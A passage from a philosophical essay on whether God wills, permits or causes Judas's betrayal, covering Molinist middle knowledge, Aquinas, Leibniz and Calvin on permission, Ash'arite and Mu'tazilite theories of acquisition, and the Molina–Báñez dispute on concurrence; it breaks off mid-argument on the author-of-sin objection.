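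Simple foreknowledge does not have this problem, since God would foresee Eve's sin only because she commits it. If Molina is right, God's knowledge of what she would do helps to explain why she sins.

Adams had already made a similar argument, and Craig, in *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument*, objected that it changes what it means for one thing to come before another in explanation. According to Craig, a fact that informs God's decision does not explain it in the way God's decision explains Eve's existence. Climenhaga and Rubio reply that explanations of different kinds can still form a chain. Suppose a friend bets a dollar that he can pick eight people who were all born on different days of the week. He loses because there are only seven days, and he pays because he lost. So a mathematical truth helps explain why he pays.

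Molinists could say instead that the facts about Eve come from her own essence, so the sin still comes from her. But those facts could have been different, and Eve did nothing to make them what they are, so having the essence of someone who would sin looks like bad luck. Molinists could also accept that an act may be free even if earlier facts fully explain it. That would be a kind of compatibilism, which most of them became Molinists to avoid.

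Flint replies that Eve could have refrained, and that the fact about her would then have been different. Adams asks how anything he does could help explain a truth that comes before God's decision to create him. Molinists have not found a convincing answer. They might say the fact merely describes what Eve does, but then it is hard to see how God could have that description before deciding whether to create her. This objection is more serious for Molinists than the charge of manipulation because it relies on the libertarian view of freedom, which they accept. Compatibilists have much less reason to worry about it.

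### A God who needs luck

*Molinism's kryptonite* (Rusavuk, 2024) concerns God's moral record rather than Eve's freedom. Its argument uses moral luck, which occurs when something outside a person's control affects how much praise or blame he deserves. In a familiar example, a man grows up in Nazi Germany and becomes a concentration camp guard, but he would have been an exemplary citizen if his family had moved to Argentina soon after his birth.

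Rusavuk thinks the Molinist God is subject to luck of this kind. With the original table God could have an honest free person, but with one entry changed he could not. He has no control over which table he gets, yet the good he can do varies with it. Rusavuk concludes that the praise God deserves must vary too. He compares God to someone who promises a tenth of his lottery winnings to charity. That person deserves praise for giving away a tenth of a thousand dollars, but Rusavuk thinks he would deserve more for giving away a tenth of a billion. Rusavuk's conclusion is awkward for believers who hold that God must deserve the greatest possible praise and that nothing outside him could limit it.

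A Molinist can answer that God does as well as anyone could with the facts he has, and so deserves as much praise as anyone could. Rusavuk replies that if the facts were bad enough, God might deserve very little praise. A superhero who performed only three brave acts would not be perfectly courageous just because nobody else had performed more. Rusavuk claims only to have shown that Molinism has greater drawbacks than its defenders thought, not to have refuted it.

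The argument depends on the lottery example. The person who wins a billion does far more good, but it isn't obvious that he deserves more credit than the one who wins a thousand and keeps the same promise. If credit depends on what someone does with the options he has, God deserves no less credit when his options are poor. By the same reasoning, anyone who blames God for not making a better world must first show that a better one was feasible.

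### When the facts leave little to choose

Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, asks what would happen if the facts left God with almost no choice. He calls this providential collapse. In one version, each possible person would live one particular life, fixed in every detail, if God created them. God could then choose only whether to create Smith, and if Smith's life included a conversation with Jones, God would have to create both men or neither. In the most extreme version, the facts also settle which creatures exist.

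The danger arises because it is hard to say what counts as a circumstance. If a person either would or would not do a thing in every possible circumstance, that includes circumstances that hold no matter what, such as two and two making four. Judas, then, either would or would not betray Jesus given that two and two make four. If he would, God cannot prevent the betrayal by changing the circumstance, because God cannot change arithmetic. God could only choose not to create Judas, so the two columns of the table would in effect become one.

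Molinists will want to say that arithmetic isn't the right sort of circumstance. Flint requires a circumstance to include all the causal activity of agents up to and at the moment of choice. Rubio tries to make this rule precise and concludes that a collapse still seems possible, though he admits he cannot prove it. Molinists could also give up the assumption that, in any given circumstance, a person either would or would not do a thing, but Rubio argues that a collapse can still occur under a standard logic without it. If they weaken the logic further, they may lose inferences they need elsewhere, including some behind Plantinga's answer to the problem of evil.

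So the argument shows at most that God might have had almost nothing to choose from, and a Molinist can reply that in fact he had plenty. Rubio thinks the mere possibility is bad enough, because Molinism was supposed to secure God's control over creation. That is a fair complaint about providence, but if God's options were very few, Judas would be no less to blame for the betrayal, and God would have a better excuse for having made him.

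### Selecting an agent and shaping one

Unlike simple foreknowledge, middle knowledge could guide God's decision to create Judas. God knew what Judas would do and could have placed him elsewhere or not created him, but created him anyway. Judas can therefore ask why God chose him, and some critics think Molinists face the same problem as Calvinists about whether God is the author of sin. But unless Climenhaga and Rubio are right, God's choice did not make Judas any less free when he betrayed Jesus.

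Molina's defence does not fit a maker who gives an agent its dispositions, because that maker partly determines how the agent will respond. Molina's God knows how each creature would respond but has no control over it. A man who wants a guard dog is in a similar position if he picks the fiercest puppy in the litter. If he instead takes a gentle puppy and beats it until it bites, he cannot say that he merely knew how it would behave. A maker is still responsible for the responses he helped determine, even if he makes several agents and chooses the one he likes best.

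## Willing an evil and permitting it

In Molina's account, God created Judas knowing that he would betray Jesus, but it does not follow that God wanted the betrayal. A woman who marries a man with a foul temper may expect him to shout at times without wanting him to. Theologians have usually said that God permits sins without willing them. They then have to explain how anything can happen that an almighty God does not want.

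### What God wants first and what he wants in the end

The First Letter to Timothy says that God wants to save everyone, yet most theologians have thought that some people are lost. Augustine read "everyone" as people of every kind, but John of Damascus took the verse literally in his eighth-century *Exposition of the Orthodox Faith*. He said that God made people to share in his goodness, and so originally wishes all of them to enter his kingdom. But God is also just, and wants sinners to be punished. John calls the original wish God's antecedent will, which comes from God himself. He calls the wish to punish God's consequent will, which "has its origin in us", because God would not wish to punish anyone if nobody sinned.

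John says that sins fall outside both of God's wills. He thinks God allows wicked actions as a concession to free will, since there is no virtue in what people do under compulsion. His example is Judas, whom God handed over to destruction after doing everything possible to save him. On this view, God wanted to save Judas and later wanted to punish him, but never wanted the betrayal.

Aquinas took over the distinction in *Whether the will of God is always fulfilled*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. His example is a just judge who wants every man to live, considered simply as a man, but wants a particular man to hang once he takes into account that the man is a murderer. Aquinas says the judge wants the hanging without qualification, while his wish for the man to live is "a willingness rather than an absolute will". In the same way, God antecedently wants to save everyone but consequently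 wants to damn some, as justice requires. Whatever God wants without qualification happens, but what he wants antecedently may not. The difference lies in whether one considers a thing alone or with all its circumstances, and God does not change his mind between the two.

The judge is more helpful for understanding punishment than for understanding sin. He did not bring the murderer into the world, and nobody suspects him of having wanted the murder. Aquinas turns to whether God wants sins in *Whether God wills evils*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

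1. Nobody wants an evil as such. People accept an evil only because it comes with some good.
2. The evil that comes with one good is the loss of another, so nobody accepts it unless he wants the first good more than the second.
3. Sin is the loss of a creature's right relation to God's own goodness.
4. God wants nothing more than his own goodness.
5. So there is no good for whose sake God would want a sin.

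Aquinas concludes that God "wills to permit evil to be done". He treats punishment and natural decay differently, because God wills these indirectly by willing justice and the order of nature. In *De veritate* he adds that God's will still takes effect when God punishes a sinner, although God never willed the failure that made the punishment just.

Some theologians had proposed that God does not want evil but does want evil to happen, because good comes of it. Aquinas replies that good comes of evil only by accident. For example, the tyrants who persecuted the martyrs did not intend to display the martyrs' patience. That is true of the tyrants, but the question was what God intended, and he might have allowed the persecution for that purpose.

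### Leibniz's combination of wants

The German philosopher G. W. Leibniz (1646–1716) explained in his *Theodicy* how God's many antecedent wants produce one decision. God is drawn to each good in proportion to how good it is, and opposed to each evil in proportion to how bad it is. Together these wants produce his consequent will, as several forces acting on one body produce a single motion. For example, two men towing a boat from opposite banks of a canal move it down the middle, though neither is pulling in that direction.

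In *Making the Case for God in terms of his Justice*, a shorter Latin treatment, Leibniz insists that God's antecedent wants are serious. Each would take full effect if nothing opposed it, and each influences the result even when others outweigh it. He notes that some authors use "antecedent" for what God wants before taking human actions into account, which is close to what John meant. Leibniz, like Aquinas, uses it for what God wants when he considers one good by itself. John describes God as responding to sins that creatures have introduced, whereas Leibniz describes him as considering a whole world, sins included, and deciding whether to create it.

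Someone can choose an outcome that he does not want for itself. For example, a father wants three things on Saturday evening: for his two children to learn to manage by themselves (strength 5), to see his sick mother (strength 4), and for the children not to fight (strength 3). He knows that the children will fight if he leaves them alone.

| What he could do | Children learn to manage | He sees his mother | No fight | Total |
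|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Take the children with him | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Leave the children at home | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

The father leaves them at home, and they fight. He has no desire for a fight and one desire against it, but the option that scores highest includes the fight. His desire to avoid it still matters, because if a neighbour could sit downstairs and keep the peace while reducing independence by only two points, the total would be 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and he would ask the neighbour.

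Leibniz thinks God chooses among possible worlds in roughly this way, and that even the best of them contains some sin. But he denies that God treats sin as just another harm to weigh against benefits. In his view, God may use suffering as a means, for example to punish or to prevent something worse, but may allow sin only as a *sine qua non*, a condition without which he could not create the best world.

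### What permission requires

To permit an act, according to Leibniz, is not to prevent it when someone else does it, and what the permitter wills is his own permission and not the act. Ordinary usage is a little narrower. A householder who sleeps through a burglary does not permit it, and neither does one whom the burglars have tied to a chair. Spelled out more fully, a maker permits an evil if:

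1. he knows that it will happen, or at least that it may;
2. he could prevent it;
3. he does not prevent it;
4. he does not aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

In Judas's case, the first condition holds on nearly every view, although an open theist would say that God knew only of a risk when he made Judas. The second holds even if John of Damascus is right that God did everything possible to save Judas, because God could still have kept him out of the Twelve or never made him. The third condition holds because the betrayal happened.

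The fourth is much less certain. In Acts, Peter says that Jesus went to his death by God's deliberate plan, and the disciples say in a prayer that Herod and Pilate did what God had already decided. If God planned the execution, he seems to have aimed at something that people could bring about only by doing wrong. A defender can answer that God wanted Jesus's death for the good it would do and only permitted the treachery. This is a reasonable thing to say about Judas, since the chief priests might have managed without him, but it is harder to say about the men who condemned Jesus.

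### Calvin against bare permission

Calvin thought the distinction was an evasion. In *The Instrumentality of the Wicked Employed by God*, a chapter of his *Institutes*, he accuses those who invented it of defending God's justice with an untruth. Much of his case comes from Bible stories in which God does more than permit evil. When robbers carry off Job's property, Job says that the Lord has taken it away. When God wants King Ahab deceived, he sends a lying spirit to speak through Ahab's prophets. Calvin thinks it would be ridiculous for a judge merely to permit a sentence that he has sent his own officers to carry out. He also rejects the picture of God sitting in a watchtower, waiting to see what people will do.

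Calvin also argues from God's omnipotence, without relying on particular stories. In a later book of *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, he asks, "why do we say that he permits, but just because he wills?" Nobody can force an almighty God to tolerate anything, so if he lets Adam fall when he could keep him upright, he must, all things considered, prefer that Adam fall. Calvin finds it incredible that God made the noblest of his creatures without deciding what would become of him.

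One of Calvin's opponents replied with Jesus's parable of the prodigal son, whose father lets him leave home and waste his money. It would be absurd to say that the father willed this waste. Calvin granted that people ordinarily distinguish permitting from commanding, but said the real dispute was whether God governs human actions or watches them as an idle spectator. This leaves out positions in between, such as John of Damascus's view that people make their own choices but God influences how those choices turn out.

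Calvin's general argument also shows only that God wills to permit sin, which Aquinas had already accepted. A host can willingly let his guests smoke and still wish they wouldn't. To show that God wills the sin itself, Calvin must also rely on his belief that God foresees what people will do only because he has decreed it. A host who had also decided that his guests would smoke could hardly claim that he was only permitting it.

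Calvin still denies that sinners can plead obedience to God, because he distinguishes what God decrees from what God commands. God decreed that Absalom would sleep with the wives of his father, King David, as a punishment for David's adultery, but he never told Absalom to do it. Absalom broke God's law for reasons of his own. Calvin borrows an example from Augustine about two sons whose fathers God wills to die. The good son wants his father to live, and the bad son wants his father dead. The good son is the better man even though his wish differs from God's will, so wanting what God has planned neither earns a person credit nor excuses them.

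This is a good answer to Judas, who cannot defend himself by pointing out that God also meant Jesus to die. It does less to defend God, because having a better purpose than Judas does not show that God was entitled to use Judas's treachery to achieve it. Calvin admits that he can't explain how God both wills and does not will the same thing, and tells his readers to accept that the matter is beyond their understanding.

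Those who keep the distinction think that God's goodness depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* describes a "holiness problem" that worried Leibniz and his predecessors: if God is the author of evil, he cannot be morally pure. Fergusson finds another reason in Christian prayer. Christians ask that God's will be done, which suggests that much of what happens goes against it, and the laments in the Psalms and Job suggest the same. Even the Reformed theologians after Calvin allowed for a permissive kind of willing when they wrote about sin. Fergusson suspects that this reveals a weakness in their position, but he doubts that Christian theology can do without the distinction.

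### Can a maker who determines everything permit anything?

A lock-keeper permits a flood if the river is rising and he leaves the gates open. If he also controls the rain and has made the river rise, it would be odd to say that he permits the flood, even if he dislikes floods. Yet he still meets the four conditions, since he knows about the flood, could prevent it, does not prevent it and does not aim at it. The conditions are not quite enough, because they only work if the evil comes from something the permitter did not start.

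If God determines every choice, there is no evil that he merely permits. Mawson, in *The problem of evil and moral indifference*, quotes the philosopher David Hume, who argues that a man who sets off a mine is answerable for the explosion whether the fuse is long or short. Hume concludes that whoever starts a chain of necessary causes is the author of everything in it. Calvin could reply, as he did about the murderer's sword, that Judas acts wilfully. That keeps Judas to blame, but God would still have caused the betrayal rather than merely permitted it.

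Some determinists still say that God permits evil. Edwards compares God to the sun, which brings darkness only by withdrawing. Leibniz believed that God's decrees and earlier causes make every choice certain, though not strictly necessary. But he also believed that God does not decide which goods are possible without which evils. He thought these limits were eternal truths, which God understands but cannot change by willing, and that because of them even the best possible world contains some sin.

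This gives "permit" a clear meaning, but a weaker one than John gave it. John's God leaves it to Judas whether the betrayal happens, whereas Leibniz's God chooses a world in which it certainly will. A maker who determines everything can say that he did not aim at the evil, but not that he left the decision to someone else.

### Means, side effects and who arranged them

Whether such a maker wills an evil or only permits it depends on what he is aiming at. One landlord turns off the heating in January so that his tenants will leave. Another turns it off for a week to replace a dangerous boiler. Both know that the tenants will be cold. The first landlord is using the cold as a means to drive his tenants out, so his plan fails if they borrow stoves and stay warm. For the second landlord the cold is a side effect, so he is relieved if his tenants stay warm.

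Aquinas gives this difference little importance in his article on whether God wills evils. He says a lion kills a stag as a means of getting food, and he groups the killing with evils that merely accompany a good. Leibniz is stricter and follows Paul's rule against doing evil so that good may come. He denies that sin is ever a legitimate means, even for God.

Leibniz's rule causes trouble for one of John of Damascus's examples. John says that God sometimes lets a man who is proud of his virtue fall into fornication, so that he will see his weakness and confess. If the man resists the temptation, the cure does not work, so the sin looks like a means. A defender could say that God only wants the man to be humble and would be glad if it happened some other way, but the first landlord would also have been glad if his tenants had left without getting cold.

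The crucifixion is an even harder case. If Judas had changed his mind, the priests might have found another informer, so his treachery could count as a side effect. But if everyone involved had changed their minds, there would have been no crucifixion, and Calvin asks where our redemption would be then. A defender can say that God needed Jesus's death but not anyone's malice, and that executioners who sincerely believed him guilty would have served just as well. That may be true, but people can excuse almost anything by describing their purposes this narrowly. A man who pushes a rival off a roof could say that he only wanted him off the roof and that his injuries were a side effect.

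Willing an evil is especially hard to distinguish from permitting it when the maker has arranged the whole situation. Ad Fontes' *Fate, Fortune, and Providence with Vermigli* reports an example that the Italian reformer Peter Martyr Vermigli took from Aquinas. A master sends two servants to the same place. They think they have met by chance, but he intended the meeting. Suppose the servants hate each other and the master knows they will fight. If both errands must be done at the town's only market, during the one hour it is open, he can plausibly say that the fight was an unwelcome side effect. If he could just as easily have sent them on different days, few people will believe him. And if he also built the market, set its hours and hired these two men, he arranged almost everything that connected the errands with the fight.

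Circumstances they did not choose often force ordinary people to accept side effects. A maker who chose the circumstances needs to point to something outside his control that tied the good to the evil. Molina can point to the facts about what free creatures would do, and Leibniz to his eternal truths. But nobody except the maker is in a good position to check such a claim. *God’s Will And God’s Love*, a modern statement of Aquinas's view, admits that we sometimes cannot see the higher good for which God permits an evil.

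### Permission and innocence

A person can be to blame for an evil they only permitted, although people often treat "he only permitted it" as an acquittal. If a night nurse hears a patient choking and finishes her tea instead of helping, she permits the patient's death. She may have nothing against the patient, but she knows what is happening and could prevent the death, so she does wrong by permitting it.

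Leibniz holds that nobody, God included, should permit another person's sin unless preventing it would itself be wrong. An officer guarding an important post in time of danger should not leave it to stop two soldiers in the town from killing each other. But Leibniz condemns a queen who permits a crime on the pretext of saving the state, because the crime is certain while the danger to the state is doubtful. He thinks God escapes this criticism because God is never in doubt about what is best and would fail in what he owes to his own goodness if he chose anything less. *A Deontological Theodicy* offers a different defence. God could be blameless for allowing an evil if he could prevent it only by doing something he had no right to do, even if the world was worse as a result.

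On either account, the maker's defence is his reason for not stepping in. Merely not wanting the evil doesn't excuse him, any more than it excuses a company that releases a system with a known failure rate. Judas is equally guilty whether God planned the betrayal or permitted it, since Judas sold Jesus for silver either way. But God has to justify using Judas if he intended the betrayal, and not stopping him if he permitted it.

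## Who performs an act that God creates: Mu'tazilites, Ash'arites and Latin concurrence

Saying that God permitted the betrayal assumes that someone else carried it out. But if nothing can happen without God's power, God also had some part in Judas walking to the chief priests and speaking to them. Muslim and Christian theologians disagreed about how large that part was and what it left for Judas to do.

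### A power over opposites

The Mu'tazilites gave God the smallest part in human acts, saying that he supplies the power with which people produce their own acts. They thought punishment would otherwise be unjust. Abrahamov (1989), in *A re-examination of al-Ash‘arī's theory of kasb according to Kitab al-Luma‛*, sums up their principle as "ought implies can".

By the tenth century the leading branch of the Mu'tazilite school was in Basra, in southern Iraq. Thiele (2016), in *Conceptions of Self-Determination in Fourth/Tenth-Century Muslim Theology*, describes the Basrans' theory that power is something real in the body, which a person has before he acts. It is a power over opposites, so whoever can speak can also keep silent, and the power makes neither necessary. On this view, the same power would have let Judas make his offer to the chief priests or walk away, and only Judas brought about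 the act he chose.

The Basrans pointed out that people's acts ordinarily follow their intentions. A later Mu'tazilite, Ibn al-Malahimi (died 1141), thought everyone knows immediately that they produce their own acts. He said that only stubborn theologians deny this, and that they drop the pretence in everyday life (Adamson and Benevich 2023, *The Heirs of Avicenna*). Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (died 1209), an Ash'arite, asked whether a man who decides to walk has also decided to decide. That is much less obvious from introspection, even if Ibn al-Malahimi was right about acts.

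Although the Basrans appealed to intentions, they denied that a will or a motive makes an act happen. They argued that if the power to act also required a motive, the person would no longer control the act. They accepted that a very strong motive makes an act very likely. But people also do pointless things, and the Basrans thought that even a sleeper who turns over is acting, though he has no motive. Intention mattered more to blame, because in their view a lie deserves blame for the bad intention behind it, so producing an act was not always enough to make a person guilty.

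### Why one act and not the other

Al-Ash'ari and some Mu'tazilites objected that a power over opposites is equally a power to do either one. If Judas's power was enough by itself for an offer and also for a refusal, it is hard to see why he did not do both at once, which is impossible. If it produced only the offer, something else must explain why.

A Basran could answer that people sometimes choose without a reason. The Ash'arite al-Ghazali (died 1111) illustrated God's freedom with a man who takes one of two similar dates for no reason. According to Adamson and Benevich, al-Razi did not believe that human beings do this. He suspected that hidden causes settle such choices, and he imagined a traveller who stops in the road until something settles his choice. Even if people can choose as al-Ghazali's man does, he is a poor model for blame, because Judas had a reason for what he did and people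 who blame him care what it was.

Abu al-Husayn al-Basri (died 1044) broke with his Basran teacher, Abd al-Jabbar, and said that every act needs a motive. When motives conflict, the stronger one determines what the person does. He held that even a sleeper has motives, which come from his dream and which he may forget on waking. Abu al-Husayn compared a motive to a tool. A tailor without a needle cannot sew, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a reluctant man keeps his power to act and will use it once his motives change, whereas someone who lacks the power cannot act whatever his motives. Edwards made much the same distinction between moral and natural inability seven centuries later.

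Abu al-Husayn could now explain why one act occurs, but he may have conceded too much to determinism. According to Madelung's *The Late Mu‘tazila and Determinism* (2019), al-Razi built his determinism on Abu al-Husayn's claim. Al-Razi argued that people act on what they believe will benefit them, that they do not simply choose their beliefs, and that the causes of those beliefs go back to God. Moyikkal's *From Kasb to Ikhtiyār* (2024) quotes his conclusion that a human being is "compelled in his choosing". Ibn al-Malahimi tried to avoid this conclusion by saying that a motive makes an act more appropriate without guaranteeing it. Al-Razi replied that the motive would then not fully explain the act. Mu'tazilites therefore had to accept either that an act has no full explanation or that its explanation lies partly outside the person.

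### Trembling and walking

Al-Ash'ari had been a pupil of al-Jubba'i, one of the founders of the Basran system, but he began from God's power instead of God's justice. He thought that if anything came about without God, God would be weak. A step begins to exist when someone takes it, and only God brings things into existence, so in his view God creates the step. God creates sins too. Al-Ash'ari also held that people can do only what they actually do: "If the unbeliever were capable of believing, he would believe."

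Later Ash'arites also argued that God and a human being cannot both have power over the same act, because they might disagree about it. The philosopher al-Tusi (died 1274) answered that God could have the power and leave it unused. Another Ash'arite argument was that a creator must know exactly what he is making, and people do not know their acts well enough to have created them. A man who hits a mark with a stone can't hit precisely the same spot with the next one, and nobody writes a word twice without small differences. This argument is not very convincing, because a woman can write a letter on purpose without planning the exact curve of each stroke.

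Al-Ash'ari nevertheless saw a difference between trembling with fever and walking across a room, which anyone who has done both can feel. God creates both movements, but he leaves the trembling man powerless to stop, whereas he gives the walking man a created power for that particular walk. Al-Ash'ari calls the trembling a necessary act and says that the man acquires the walk. By his definition of acquisition (*kasb* in Arabic), a person acquires an act when it comes from him through a created power.

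In the Qur'an the verb "acquire" often describes deeds for which people must answer. Dirar ibn Amr, a theologian who died in about 815, had said that every human act has two agents: God, who creates it, and the person, who acquires it. Al-Ash'ari kept the word but held that God is the only real agent. He still avoided saying that God walks when a person walks. He reasoned that the thing that moves is the one in which the movement occurs, so God can create movement in a person without moving. Al-Ash'ari argued that God can likewise create an evil act without being an evildoer. This is less obvious, because people call someone an evildoer for what he causes in others as well as for what happens in him.

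Unlike the Mu'tazilite power, the created power comes into existence together with the act, serves for that act alone and lasts only an instant. In a passage that Abrahamov quotes, al-Ash'ari argues that an act cannot depend on a power that has already gone, any more than someone could cut with a sword after God had turned it into a reed. So the power must exist when the person acts, but it could also have existed a moment earlier, unless one accepts the Ash'arite doctrine that no such quality lasts from one instant to the next.

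### Answerable without an alternative

If Judas had power only to make his offer, he could not have kept silent. In his surviving works, al-Ash'ari does not directly say why Judas should still answer for it. Thiele finds the most likely reason in a passage where al-Ash'ari says that a man who knowingly does something against his will shows weakness. The trembling man is weak in this way because he would stop if he could, but the walking man is doing what he wants. On this reading, people are answerable for acts that match their will, even when they could not have acted otherwise. Thiele compares this to John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room because he likes it there, without knowing that the door is locked.

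Al-Ash'ari also had to explain how God could command an unbeliever to believe. As Abrahamov explains, al-Ash'ari distinguished being disabled from being busy doing the opposite. Someone who has lost his hands cannot write at all, while someone with healthy hands may lack the power to write at this moment only because he is using them for something else. Likewise, the unbeliever lacks the power to believe because he is busy disbelieving, and he may believe tomorrow.

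The distinction is reasonable, but the unbeliever can complain that God is the one who keeps him occupied, since God creates his disbelief and, on Abrahamov's reading, also his wish to disbelieve. Walking feels different from trembling because the walker wants to move, but he cannot tell from the feeling where the want came from. Abrahamov concludes that al-Ash'ari set out to defend God's power and took human responsibility for granted, without ever trying to prove it.

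Scholars label this position differently. Thiele calls al-Ash'ari a "hard determinist", a term philosophers usually keep for people who think determinism rules out freedom and, with it, blame. Thiele means that al-Ash'ari denied the freedom to do otherwise, and the same article describes al-Ash'ari as holding people responsible for what they do willingly. Adamson and Benevich call the Ash'arites compatibilists and find no hard determinists in al-Razi's survey of theories of action. The disagreement is mostly about words. Al-Ash'ari thought that a person whose act God determines cannot do otherwise but can still deserve blame.

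### Does the created power do anything?

In a 1966 article, the historian Richard Frank argued that by "through a created power" al-Ash'ari meant a real causal power. On this reading, God creates the power at the moment of the act, and the power produces the act. The act is truly the person's because the power is a feature of that person. If Frank is right, al-Ash'ari had a complete theory in which God and the human being each play a real part.

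Abrahamov rejects this reading. The Arabic preposition *bi-*, translated here as "through", can introduce a cause, an instrument, a condition or something that merely happens at the same time. Al-Ash'ari knew the usual terms for causes but did not apply them to this power, and later members of his school reported that he thought the power had no effect. Abrahamov therefore takes the power to be a necessary condition of the act but not its cause.

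Taskin agrees in *An Occasionalist Reading of Al‐Ashʿarī's Theory of Kasb in Kitāb al‐Lumaʿ*, and points out that al-Ash'ari uses the same phrase about so-called natural causes, although he never thinks they have any effect of their own. Taskin adds that Frank's reading would bring al-Ash'ari close to the view that God merely keeps things in existence while they cause effects themselves.

The evidence seems to favour Abrahamov and Taskin, since al-Ash'ari insists that there is no agent but God. But if they are right, the created power barely connects a person with his act, because it distinguishes walking from trembling but does not produce the walking.

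### Al-Baqillani on the human share

Al-Baqillani (died 1013), a third-generation Ash'arite, tried to give human beings a larger role in their acts. He denied that acquiring an act depends on willing it, because willing is itself an act that people acquire, so each act of will would require an earlier one, in an infinite regress. People can also will things that turn out to be impossible. He therefore tied acquisition to a person's power over the act and choice of it, though a critic could ask why choices do not start the same regress.

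In one of his last works he offered three accounts of what the power does, which Thiele pieces together from damaged manuscripts:

1. The power changes the person. It puts him in a real state of being powerful, which the trembling man lacks.
2. The power relates the person to the act, much as sight relates someone to what she sees. A woman who sees a tree has a real connection with it, though her seeing does not make it exist.
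3. The power gives the act an attribute. God creates the act, but the attribute is due to the human power, and God's commands, praise, blame and punishment apply to the attribute.

The last account is the only one in which the person is responsible for something he himself makes. A later writer, al-Shahrastani, explained that God creates a movement and the person determines whether it is, for instance, sitting down or praying. Thiele thinks this is al-Shahrastani's own adaptation, but it shows why the idea is attractive. Judas would be responsible for making the movement of his head towards Jesus's face a betrayal, even though God created the movement.

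The difficulty is where the attribute comes from. If Judas produces it by himself, something real does not come from God, and the Ash'arites have conceded part of the Mu'tazilite position. If God creates the attribute as well, Judas's power has again done nothing. Al-Baqillani also says in his second account that the power does not give the act an attribute, which looks like a contradiction. Thiele suggests that al-Baqillani thought human power works differently in different circumstances, but has not found where he specifies them.

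### "An empty name"

Al-Ash'ari denied that people produce their acts or could do otherwise, but he said that they acquire them, and he used this to explain their guilt. Many critics, including some Ash'arites, thought that "acquisition" was a meaningless word. Al-Juwayni (died 1085) called it "a mere word, without reference to any meaning", as Moyikkal reports, and al-Razi called it an "empty name".

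The best reply is that acquisition picks out which of the acts God creates in a person count as that person's own. It does not have to explain how an act comes about, because God's creating it already explains that. A woman can own a house she did not build, and she may be responsible if a visitor falls through a rotten step. In the same way, Judas can own an act he did not create, because it took place in him, with a power of his, and as he wished.

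This gives the word a meaning, but the comparison works partly because the woman could have repaired the step. Al-Ash'ari's Judas had no such opportunity. The offer is his own mainly because he wanted to make it, so whether he is to blame depends on whether wanting is enough when God has produced the want. Edwards faced the same question about inclinations. As Abrahamov reads him, al-Ash'ari's position is harder to accept in one respect, because God creates the greed and the offer side by side and the greed does not cause the offer, whereas for Edwards, Judas's greed leads him to make it.

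### Concurrence in Molina and Báñez

Few Latin theologians thought that God was the only cause. Most held that fire really does heat water and people really do make choices, but that no creature can do anything unless God acts jointly with it. They called this concurrence. According to Solere, the Dominican Durand of Saint-Pourçain (about 1275–1334) rejected this view, partly because he thought concurrence would make God the direct cause of evil acts. Durand held that God keeps creatures in existence but leaves the acting to them, which is close to the Mu'tazilite position.

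In the late sixteenth century, Jesuits and Dominicans disagreed over how God concurs in what creatures do. In *Disputation 27* of the book that also sets out middle knowledge, Molina says that God acts with the creature, not on it. When a fire heats water, the heating is a single action that comes from God as its general cause and from the fire as its particular cause. The fire makes the action one of heating rather than of some other kind. Larraguibel Diez (2019), a critic of Molina, reports in *Razón de predestinación* that Molina compared this to two people hauling a boat, where neither has to act before the other.

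An electric bicycle may be a closer comparison. The motor helps only while the rider pedals, and it helps whichever road she takes. Molina thinks that God's general help could likewise contribute to many different acts, and that the human will determines which one occurs. God gives the same kind of help to a liar as to an honest man, so it is the liar who makes the act a sin. *Introduction to the Problem of Free Will and Divine Causality* states more generally that an effect's existence and goodness come mainly from God, while its specific nature and any defects come mainly from the creature.

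The Dominican Domingo Báñez (1528–1604) and his allies objected that this made God wait for his creatures. They held that a creature able to act but not yet acting needs God to move it. They called this physical premotion, and placed it before the creature's act in the order of explanation, not in time. Aquinas had compared God to a craftsman who puts a saw to work. Diego Nuño, another Dominican, argued that a creature's action is a real thing, so God must cause it as he causes every other real thing besides himself. Oderberg (2016), in *Divine premotion*, calls the Thomists' account of concurrence instrumental and Molina's a co-ordination view.

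A saw does not choose what to cut, which raises the question of how much free will premotion leaves. The Dominicans answered that God moves each thing according to its nature, and therefore moves free creatures to act freely. Brüntrup and Schneider, in *How Molinists Can Have Their Cake and Eat It Too*, classify this as compatibilism and summarise the Thomist answer to whether anyone can resist. A will that God moves keeps the ability to choose otherwise, but it cannot receive God's motion towards one choice and make another. In Aquinas's example, a seated Socrates is able to stand, but he cannot sit and stand at the same time. That is true, but it would not console Socrates if someone else had seated him and he could stand only when that person moved him.

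One of Molina's best arguments against premotion is about sin. A rival theologian, Francisco Zumel, held that God premoves people to their innocent acts but not to their sins. Molina replied that the same act can be innocent or sinful depending on the circumstances. Consenting to kill a man may be lawful in a just war and murderous outside one, though the act of will is otherwise identical. If the will can give the murderous consent without premotion, it can give the lawful consent without it too, and so never needs premotion.

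This works against Zumel's compromise but not against someone who holds that God moves people to both acts. Francisco Suárez accused the Dominicans of believing this, and said it made God the author of sin, as Calvin's doctrine had. Báñez answered that God causes whatever is real in a sinful act, while the defect comes from the creature's free choice. After a quarter of a century of dispute, Pope Paul V allowed both orders to defend their views and forbade anyone to call either view heretical.

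### Supplying an act and directing it

Everyone in these disputes except Durand and the Mu'tazilites thought that God was at work in Judas's betrayal itself. We therefore learn little about a maker's part from knowing that he was active when the agent acted. We learn more by asking whether his contribution would have served equally well for a different act. Judas could have used the help of Molina's God to refuse the silver. But al-Ash'ari's God created the specific offer Judas made, and Báñez's God moved Judas's will to this choice. A maker who does either of these things has settled which act takes place, so he can't describe his part as general support.

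Deciding who performed Judas's betrayal does not settle whether he is to blame for it. The Basran Mu'tazilites hold that a sleeper produces his own movement without intending anything by it, while al-Ash'ari holds a man responsible for walking even though God created the walk.

People often mistakenly treat whatever keeps an agent going as if it performed the agent's acts. An electricity company supplies current to a burglar's drill just as it does to a carpenter's, but it does not commit the burglary. People also make the opposite mistake of believing someone who directed an act when he says he only supplied the means. A father who guides his small son's hand to sign a cheque is directing the act as well as supplying the pen.

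## How much blame returns to the creator: the author-of-sin objection

If God moved Judas's will to the betrayal, or arranged events so that Judas was certain to choose it, God seems to deserve some of the blame. This is the charge that God is the author of sin, which Suárez brought against the Dominicans. Most theologians think the charge blasphemous, so they use it as an argument against any theory that seems to imply it. Against theological determinism it runs:

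1. Whoever knowingly makes an evil act certain is to blame for it.
2. If theological determinism is true, God knowingly makes every evil act certain.
3. People do commit evil acts.
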